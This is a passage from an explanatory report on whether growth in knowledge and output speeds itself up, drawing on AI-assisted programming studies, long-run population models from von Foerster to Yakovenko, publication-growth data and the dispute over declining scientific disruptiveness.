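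Jones and Tonetti would not dispute the condition, because growth explodes in their model when machines remove the weak links. The disagreement is over how long that takes. In Tadepalli's model, which lets people move to the remaining tasks, each halving of the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling on research effort fourfold if σ is 0.5. The ceiling is 100 times what people could do alone when the human share is 10 per cent, 400 times at 5 per cent, and 1,600 times at 2.5 per cent. The human share halves about every 41 years at the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business, and about every 17 years at the computer industry's rate. For growth to explode within six years, machines would have to take over the last tasks many times faster than they have taken over tasks in any sector Jones and Tonetti measured. AI might do that, since one general system can learn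 many tasks at once, but historical averages cannot show whether it will.

### Speed-ups that stall further down the line

Programming is a good place to look for slow steps because AI now writes much of the code and each later stage leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines, to agents that finish a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

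| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues use the way gains shrink between stages to estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti drew from quite different data. With a σ of 0.25, even unlimited output on one of two equally weighted tasks would raise total output by only 26 per cent.

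Release counts may understate the gain, since a team that publishes monthly can put more into each version without publishing more often. App stores provide a check on this. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores they examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Because developers chose when to adopt AI, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary programming tools to check their method.

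Scientific research may run into the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. This is a forecast by a company that builds such agents, so it is weaker evidence than the records of what programmers did.

A slow step does not always stay slow. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year, and the company reached that target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI and kept rising with experience. The gains were large in new code and barely present in old code.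 The additional pull requests were larger than before, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers elsewhere, 77.8 per cent reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. The company that He and colleagues studied kept the queue from delaying its engineers. Within months of the new target, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

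The bottleneck eased in less than a year, far faster than any historical rate of automation would suggest. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so the lighter human review did no damage that these measures could detect. But they capture only faults noticed before the study ended. They would miss an undiscovered security flaw or a gradual loss of the engineers' understanding of their own code.

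## Evidence from ten thousand years of population and economic growth

Jones and Tonetti's record of American automation covers about seventy years, and the studies of AI-assisted programming cover two or three. A growth rate that rises slowly can look constant over such short periods, so economists have also looked for self-feeding growth in estimates of the world's population and output since the last ice age. For most of that time nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so the number of people alive is a rough measure of how much food they could produce, and therefore of what they knew.

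### Infinity on a Friday

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in the journal *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it gets bigger, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his students thought people might be different, since they can communicate and cooperate, and a larger group may be better at overcoming hazards. They let the growth rate rise with the size of the population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years:

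N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the years left until late 2026, so it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. This is hyperbolic growth, with an E of about 2 if N replaces A in the growth equation. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent.

The estimated date, 2026.87, falls on 13 November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Naming the day was a joke, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that people were originally going to "choke" to death on that day, before the students and their teacher settled on "be squeezed". But von Foerster defended the mathematics seriously, and wrote a withering reply to one letter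 before learning that the letter was a joke.

The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. By 2019 it was about 1 per cent, according to the economist David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

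The formula predicted population well for a surprisingly long time. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), says that it was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The actual population did not fall below the formula's prediction until about 1993. For 2020, the formula predicted more than 25 billion people.

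### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his students had no economic theory behind their equation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that people have more surviving children whenever income rises above subsistence, until population growth brings income back down.

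This second step depends on land, because each additional farmer on the same land adds less food than the last. Suppose landowners receive a third of farm output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. Output per person is then proportional to technology divided by the cube root of the population. If technology doubles, the population must grow eightfold before income returns to subsistence, so 1 per cent better technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population grows three times as fast as technology, so the growth rate of population is proportional to its level, as von Foerster and his students had assumed.

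Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth during a period was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people at its start, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. The line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave long periods more weight, which reduces the influence of the twentieth century.

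The main earlier exceptions are disasters. By Kremer's figures, world population did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered China, and it shrank in the fourteenth, when the Black Death killed a third of Europeans. The largest exception is recent, since Kremer's line gives growth of more than 4 per cent a year at today's population, far above the actual rate.

The acceleration appears to have come from more people having ideas, rather than from ideas making other ideas easier to find. Kremer calculated that if technology had accelerated itself, with population only following, the spillover exponent φ would have to be about 4 to match the population record. A doubling of technology would then raise its own growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but there was no such increase in its growth rate.

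### The regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer's other test compares places instead of periods. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges that had joined the Americas, Australia and Tasmania to other land. The separated populations then had almost no contact until after 1492. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

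| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or fire-making |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | The last inhabitants had died out |

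The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. By chance, the two rankings would match once in 24 times for the four inhabited regions, and once in 120 for all five.

The small islands also show that knowledge can be lost. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer suggests that very small populations may forget techniques faster than they invent them, so population decline and loss of knowledge could reinforce each other.

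This is better evidence than the long series, because the two explanations predict different things. If technology grew at its own pace everywhere, a region's size should not matter. However, the comparison covers only five regions, and a larger landmass has other advantages, such as more wild species that people can farm. The density figures are also less clear-cut than the ranking, since Tasmania's range overlaps Australia's, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts.

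Kremer's model predicts the order of the population densities better than the sizes of the differences between them. To get from the estimated density of 10,000 BC to the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his long series. With that feedback, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. Kremer suggests that the figure for 10,000 BC may be too low.

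### How good are the early figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel checked the sources for data on growth before modern times and concluded that most of the data are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Using several datasets does not help much, because they rely on many of the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces much of the work to a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used the atlas, and the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on it for the years before 1500. DeLong (1998) built a series for world output on Kremer's population figures. For the centuries without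 income data, he inferred income from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. The early part of his output series is therefore mostly derived from the population figures.

An error in a single population estimate can remove the acceleration. Kremer's table lists a population of 170 million in AD 1. On that figure, growth averaged 0.037 per cent a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.061 per cent over the next 1,500. If the true population was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed.

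Kremer anticipated some of this, arguing that random errors would hide the pattern instead of creating it, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones thought in terms of spurts and plateaus, so their guesses should not favour a smooth acceleration. This is a fair answer to the problem of random errors but a weaker answer to Garfinkel, because growth in the early periods is close to zero under any theory and so can't be used to distinguish Kremer's line from a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

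Garfinkel favours a one-off jump in growth over a trend of acceleration since the start of farming. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds that a jump fits the data at least as well as the trend. The archaeological datasets he considers most reliable are, if anything, in mild tension with the trend. He also thinks, from some reading on the history of agriculture, that Kremer overstates the role of innovation in early growth.

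A comment beneath Garfinkel's essay accepts his doubts about the data but not his conclusion. The commenter argues that discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 should make people less certain of continuous acceleration, but not more confident in separate jumps. A model with several steady eras also has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit better, yet it fits the best data badly. In Kremer's table, population growth rises from about 0.2 per cent a year in the late seventeenth century to 2 per cent in the 1960s, with only one marked dip. A single transition that takes three hundred years is hard to tell apart from continuous acceleration. The acceleration after about 1650 is therefore well supported, but the pattern before 1500 is close to unknown.

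Garfinkel raises a separate problem with the theory, which is that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth if economists estimate a key number in it from recent data. Using the report's exponents, and with a third of output going to land, the population loop accelerates only if 3λ is greater than β. Kremer's estimates of 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for β easily meet this condition. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for the American economy at 3.4 in the 2017 version of their paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020, so with λ at 1 the condition is narrowly missed. Kremer counted everyone as a potential inventor, while Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which has grown much faster than population and so makes ideas look harder to find. Nobody knows which count suits farmers in 3000 BC. The result also depends on land's share of output. If it is a tenth, the loop accelerates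 with λ at 1 as long as β is below 10.

### One curve or several?

Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what a more careful statistical method would make of the figures. He used world output since 10,000 BC and a model that can be written loosely as

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B were zero, the economy would grow exponentially apart from the shocks. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises the first term by about 46 per cent. This corresponds to an E of roughly 1.55.

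The shocks matter because plagues and lucky inventions affect all later growth. They also mean that infinite output is possible in the model but not certain. Starting from output in 2019, however, the modeled chance of never reaching infinity was only about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it was 2047.

Roodman doesn't take the projection of infinite output literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He also argues that the falling research productivity found by Bloom and colleagues does not rule out acceleration. Population and capital, like technology, can grow with the economy, and growth in all three together can outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

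His estimate is less precise than its standard error of 0.05 suggests, because that figure measures only uncertainty within the model and takes the early data as given. Most observations also fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where only about a fifth should fall if the shocks were as large as the model assumes. The historical record is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because the people who compiled the figures filled the gaps with smooth guesses.

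The economist Robin Hanson (2000) used DeLong's output series but described it differently. As Roodman summarises it, Hanson treated two million years of output as the sum of several exponential processes with different speeds, all present from the start. For example, an economy might have one part that starts at a million units and doubles every 1,000 years, and another that starts at one unit and doubles every 100. After 1,000 years the fast part is still only a two-thousandth the size of the slow one. They are equal after about 2,200 years, and by year 3,000 the fast part is more than a hundred times larger. Total growth speeds up sharply, although each part grows at a constant rate.

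So an economy's growth rate can rise without any loop having an E above 1. Hanson also extrapolated from the changes in growth speed between eras and suggested that a new era could arrive with a doubling time measured in days. That extrapolation rests on a handful of eras, and the dates and speeds of the earliest ones come from the same doubtful figures.

The most recent attempt finds something of both views. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted one divided by the population against time. On such a chart a simple hyperbola becomes a straight line that heads for zero, so any departure from it is easy to see. He distinguishes four stages:

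- From 10,000 to 3000 BC population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years.
- From 3000 BC to about 1700 the growth rate itself rose, slowly at first.
- From 1700 to 2000 population followed a steeper hyperbola that pointed to infinity in 2030.
- After 2000 it dropped away from that curve.

Yakovenko derives the first two stages from one feedback loop much like Kremer's, in which the growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to population. The constant dominated while there were few people, and the population term dominated later. The model needs new parameter values around 1700, when population began to grow about four times as fast as the older curve implied. He attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and calculates that without it there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

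His early stages rest on different estimates from Kremer's. For the five thousand years after 10,000 BC, Kremer's table gives growth of 0.0045 per cent a year, and Yakovenko's curve gives about 0.036 per cent, eight times as much. Whether growth was steady or accelerating before 3000 BC depends on which set of guesses is closer to the truth.

Yakovenko's forecast is weaker still. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, which is slightly below the UN's estimate of today's population, though he uses World Bank figures that run a little lower. His formula is nearly symmetrical about the peak, so it implies 5.8 billion people by 2062. The population would have to shrink by about 75 million people a year, which is more than now die each year from all causes.

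### How the loop broke

Kremer explained the end of the acceleration in the same 1993 paper. People can have and raise only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow, but technology has no such limit in his model. As population rose, technology improved faster, until population could no longer keep up and income per person began to climb. At first, richer families had more surviving children. Above a certain income they had fewer, partly because higher wages meant parents gave up more income to spend time raising children, and partly because children stayed longer in education.

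Women had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, dpa-AFX reports. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believe that the fertility rate probably fell in 2026 below the level needed to replace the population, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

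The growth equation multiplies the strengths of the steps in each route, so when people no longer have more children as they get richer, the route through people contributes nothing, however inventive each person is. With Kremer's estimates and a land share of a third, the direct route from ideas to ideas contributes 0.4 to E and the route through people contributes 3.6. Without the route through people, E falls from 4 to 0.4.

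Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this break to explain why world output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. While population could rise with output, growth reinforced itself, and once population could not, growth became steady. Roodman finds this less satisfying, because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. If people were the ultimate source of growth, income growth should have slowed as well. Jones would reply that the share of Americans doing research rose, which hid the effect of slower population growth for a time.

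The break came from outside research, since no change in the difficulty of inventing things in the 1960s would explain why families became smaller. The loop also helped to cause its own end, because the higher incomes it produced changed how people behaved. The 1960 formula fitted past data well but did not predict the break. Growth was strongest relative to the formula in 1963, just as it began to fall, when population was growing at 2.3 per cent a year and the formula implied 1.6 per cent. The total took another thirty years to drop below the formula.

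A feedback loop can also stall temporarily. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth since the beginning of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by about the year 1000. By Kremer's figures, the population in 1000 was less than double that of 200 BC.

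## Evidence from counts of papers, patents and breakthroughs

For most of history, population is the best available stand-in for how much people knew. From 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared, papers and later patents provide a more direct record, though counting them may measure only how much work people did, not how much knowledge they added.

### Price's curve and its ceiling

According to SciTechDaily, Derek de Solla Price found early evidence that science grows exponentially when he stacked old journals in order and noticed that the heights of the stacks followed an exponential curve. By 1960 he had concluded that science had grown by 4.7 per cent a year since the seventeenth century. At that rate it doubles every 15 years and grows tenfold every half-century. Price stated this as a general law, "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". In the growth equation, this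 means E equals 1, since the yearly addition is proportional to the stock.

In 1963 Price also forecast that this growth would end. He expected science to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling, because people and money for research are limited. If 1 per cent of a population are scientists, and their number grows by 4.7 per cent a year while the population grows by 1 per cent, everyone would be a scientist within 130 years. The forecast is hard to check early on, because when a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth.

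In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) tested both ideas on four databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions, which goes back to 1665. They calculated the cumulative number of publications for each year and fitted one model to all four series, estimating from the data when the growth rate changed. Where a database lacked early years, they estimated the missing values from the other databases.

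A single exponential curve fitted to all the literature gives growth of 4.10 per cent a year, with the number of publications doubling every 17.3 years. It fits better than a logistic curve, so Bornmann and colleagues reject Price's prediction that growth would level off. The logistic curve fits slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone, but a series of exponential segments with different growth rates fits much better than either curve.

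| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

Adding a separate period for the Second World War barely improves the fit. The literature grew fastest during the Industrial Revolution, slowed during the depressions and world wars, and then sped up again, but not to its earlier rate. From 1952 to 2018 the stock of publications grew about 26-fold. If E had been even 1.1, this increase would have raised the growth rate by almost 40 per cent, but a constant rate fits the whole period well.

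These figures are approximate. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, which used only Web of Science data for 1980 to 2012, found growth of 2.96 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 24 years. A 2018 review by Fortunato and colleagues, which the newer study quotes, gave an average doubling time of 15 years. The jump around 1810 depends on pre-1900 data, much of which is estimated. Bornmann and colleagues leave open why the growth rates differ.

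A 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for the growing number of co-authors on each paper, it found that the typical scientist's output had not risen, and in most cases had fallen. The literature grew because there were more scientists. On this evidence, a count of papers mostly measures research effort, the L in Jones's equation, and can't be used to measure how strongly existing knowledge speeds up discovery.

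### How knowledge came to double every 73 days

Popular writers quote much shorter doubling times, which also shrink over time. The best known come from the "knowledge doubling curve" of the American designer Buckminster Fuller. Futurist Gerd's *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2014) repeats a 2013 version in which knowledge doubled every century until 1900, every 25 years by the end of the Second World War and every 13 months by 2013, and would eventually double every 12 hours.

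Fuller died in 1983, so the last two figures cannot be his. The post credits the 12-hour figure to IBM and to the "internet of things", the network of online sensors and appliances. These devices produce data, so what the curve measures changes partway along. The post also says that nanotechnology doubles every two years and clinical knowledge every 18 months, yet it gives 13 months as the average for all knowledge, which may include slower fields.

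If knowledge had really doubled every 13 months since 2013, there would now be about 4,000 times as much of it. Doubling every 12 hours would multiply it a billionfold in 15 days.

The medical version of the doubling claim has had more influence, because teachers of medicine use it to argue for changing how doctors train. In 2016 *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education* gave the doubling time of medical knowledge as 50 years in 1950, 3.5 years in 2010 and a projected 73 days in 2020. In 2025 *Precision education* presented the projection as fact, stating that the doubling time fell to about 73 days in 2021.

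In an article for Hektoen International (2023), Edward Tabor looked for the origin of the number. Of 20 relevant mentions he found online, 19 cited the same figure from Peter Densen, whose 2011 article offered no evidence for it. A 2023 review article also cited Densen but changed the date from 2020 to 2010. The problem is older than Densen's article. In *Re: knowledge doubling* (1999), Bradbury replied to a mailing-list subscriber who had seen doubling times from 2 to 15 years but never a source, and Bradbury had never seen one either.

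If medical knowledge doubled every 73 days, it would double five times a year, growing 32-fold. What doctors knew on 1 January would make up 3 per cent of the total by the end of December. After ten years, medical knowledge would have grown by a factor of about a million billion.

The figure also conflicts with the claim that usually accompanies it. According to *The Rare Bone Disease TeleECHO Program*, what students learned in their first three years a decade ago is only 6 per cent of what is known today. That is about a sixteenth, or four doublings in ten years. But if the doubling time had shrunk evenly from 3.5 years in 2010 to 73 days in 2020, knowledge would have doubled almost nine times, and the students' share would be a quarter of 1 per cent.

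In Bornmann and colleagues' data, the life sciences literature, which includes medicine, has grown by 4.79 per cent a year since 1945, doubling about every 15 years. The popular series therefore starts too slow and ends far too fast, which makes steady growth look like dramatic acceleration. A doubling time of 73 days is even less plausible for medical knowledge than for papers. *The augmented physician* (2026) points out that much of the new literature consists of refinements in subspecialties, studies of variable quality and exploratory findings. The basic approach to common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure stays stable for long periods.

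### Scoring how far a paper changes its field

Counting only the papers that change the direction of research should give a better measure of discovery. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a way to find them in 2017, the consolidation-disruption or CD index. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite the paper and stop citing the work it was built on. The formula is

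CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 5, B is 3 and R is 2, the score is (5 − 3)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.2. Scores run from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Researchers usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

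Two Nobel-winning papers illustrate the difference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because it displaced rival models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating how electrons behave in materials scores −0.22 because it made the theorems it used more important.

If R, the number of works that cite only the references, rises from 2 to 200, the score in the example drops from 0.2 to 0.01, even though the citations to the paper itself have not changed. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) notes that R tends to dominate the index in practice, and that some researchers leave it out. A paper with no references has no B or R, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

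Park, Leahey and Funk, in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021; final version in *Nature*, 2023), applied the index to about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million American patents. Average scores fell for both, most steeply in the early years. Scores for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, scores for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications, and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine.

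"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also presents evidence that doesn't depend on citations. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" were common in early paper titles, and verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" in later ones. The number of different words in titles, divided by the total number of words, fell by more than three-quarters. That ratio falls as any body of text gets longer, because common words recur, so part of the drop may be due to the growing number of titles.

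Meanwhile, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed nearly constant. Park and colleagues doubt that researchers have simply used up the easy discoveries, since different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at similar times. They suggest that scientists rely on a narrower range of earlier work. Researchers increasingly cite the same famous papers, their own papers and older papers.

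### Papers that seemed to have no references

Vincent Holst and his colleagues noticed that a chart in the *Nature* paper was missing the bar for the highest scores. A bug in the plotting software had left out every work with a score of exactly 1, though the averages still included them. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) counted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score.

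Most of the patents had no references in the database. Holst and colleagues checked the papers in SciSciNet, an open database, because the publisher of Web of Science doesn't allow its records to be shared. There, 97 per cent of the papers with a perfect score had no references. The team then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents at random and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Their references were missing from the data, and this was more common for older documents.

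Missing references can produce a large fall in the average score without any change in science. Suppose that every paper with recorded references scores 0, and that the 36 per cent of records without references score 1. The average is then 0.36, the starting value for the physical sciences, and it falls to 0 as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

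*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) attributes the missing references to patent data that begin in 1976. A patent from 1980 that cites inventions from the 1960s therefore appears to cite little or nothing. With the older references restored, the measured decline in disruptiveness is smaller, and the number of highly disruptive patents recovers after 2008, especially in information technology.

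Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that citation inflation lowers the average score even if the database is perfect and new papers are as original as ever. As more papers appear and their reference lists get longer, later works become more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references, which raises B and R.

### The reply and the count of studies

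Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reran the analysis with their critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references. Disruptiveness scores still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that 0.082 is close to the difference in score between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

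Both sides have a point. A fall of 0.082 is large compared with the narrow range in which most papers score, but it is only about a fifth of the fall in the averages quoted above for the social and physical sciences. For patents, roughly half of the fall remains. The model also adjusts for changing citation habits, so missing references may not explain all of the difference. Park and colleagues stress that the remaining declines are statistically significant, but with more than 20 million papers even a tiny decline would be, so the size of the decline matters more.

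The reply is stronger on the quality of the critics' data. Holst and colleagues' sample from SciSciNet included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would normally have references. Such material fell from 40 per cent of the sample in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010, which could itself explain why works without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which recorded references for 45 of them.

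This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the 972,161 papers with perfect scores came from Park and colleagues' own data, and the decline nearly vanished there too when Holst and colleagues removed them. However, removing them also removes any papers that deserved a perfect score. Some famous papers really did cite nothing, including the one in which Dennis Gabor introduced holography.

*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title to say that faults in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline. Their university went further, announcing that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected (VUB, 2026). INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, announced that Park's team had refuted the criticism. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reported that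 Holst's team had also reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and stood by its conclusion, while Funk said the team had done the reconstruction improperly.

Curry and Waltman (2026) point out in *Disruption eruption* that outsiders can't easily settle this dispute because the Web of Science data are not open. They also criticise *Nature* for taking three years to publish the exchange. In that time, the original finding reached a Trump administration policy paper on science funding.

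Park, Leahey and Funk also cite the number of other studies that agree with them as evidence. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they and two co-authors list 105 studies and report that the large majority find a decline. They selected the studies mainly from works that cite four earlier papers, two of which Funk co-wrote.

Many of the 105 studies apply versions of the same index to the same few databases, so they share the index's faults and are not independent tests. The inventory includes Holst and colleagues' own critique as evidence of decline, because the yearly effects in their model are negative and statistically significant. Other entries do not measure a trend in disruption. One reports that predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee, have gained market share and that their papers are less disruptive.

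Some studies don't use citations, and these are more useful. One uses the wording of patents and finds that disruptive potential in 2010 was about a quarter of its peak. Others find that in car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints, early works were the most original, but this is weak evidence about science because the first works in any genre have fewer earlier works to resemble. The exceptions to the decline are more telling, because a fault that lowered every score in the same way would not explain why disruption rose in AI research after 2014 and in fetal surgery.

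### Wording, crowding and age

Researchers can also look for breakthroughs by checking whether a patent's language is new and whether later patents adopt it. A 2025 study by Alex Yang, included in Wu and colleagues' inventory, compares a text-based measure of breakthrough patents with the CD index for more than 6 million American patents. The CD index falls steadily from 1980, while the text measure rises and falls with the economy. Someone using only the text measure would not conclude that invention had been slowing for decades. The two text-based results disagree with each other, and one also disagrees with the citation data, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of data.

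In a 2021 study of 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans found that the share of disruptive papers drops from about 49 per cent to 13 per cent as fields grow. They suggest that when a field publishes more than anyone can read, researchers keep citing the papers everybody already knows, and it is hard for new ideas to get enough attention to replace them.

This result bears on whether knowledge speeds up its own growth, because the larger stock is itself the obstacle. The problem with R also affects it less. Adding works that cite only the references pulls a score towards 0 but can't change its sign, so the share of papers that score above 0 stays the same. Longer reference lists can still change that share, by making later works cite a paper's references as well as the paper, which moves them from F to B. The most-cited papers might also hold their place because they are right, in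 which case slow turnover would not be evidence of a problem.

The age of scientists may also matter. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As scientists got older, they became less likely to produce disruptive work and more attached to papers from early in their careers. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, American scholars began to cite older work than their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65. Governments can change retirement rules, so this part of any decline would be reversible.

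### From scores to growth rates

Even if the fall in the CD index were entirely real, it would not show that discovery has slowed, because the index is an average per paper and the number of papers has grown. The literature grew about 25-fold between 1945 and 2010, assuming the postwar growth rate held throughout. In the social sciences the average score fell to a thirteenth of its starting value, so the sum of all the scores published in a year would nearly have doubled. In the physical sciences the average fell to 0, so the sum would also have fallen to 0, which would wrongly imply that physicists and chemists discovered nothing in 2010. The sum does not measure the quantity of knowledge, because the scores measure how researchers cite one another.

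The number of highly disruptive papers published each year, which has stayed constant, is a better guide to the growth of knowledge. If each of these papers adds about the same amount, knowledge grows linearly, as Kang and colleagues found with their network index. Because research effort rose many times over, linear growth is consistent with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

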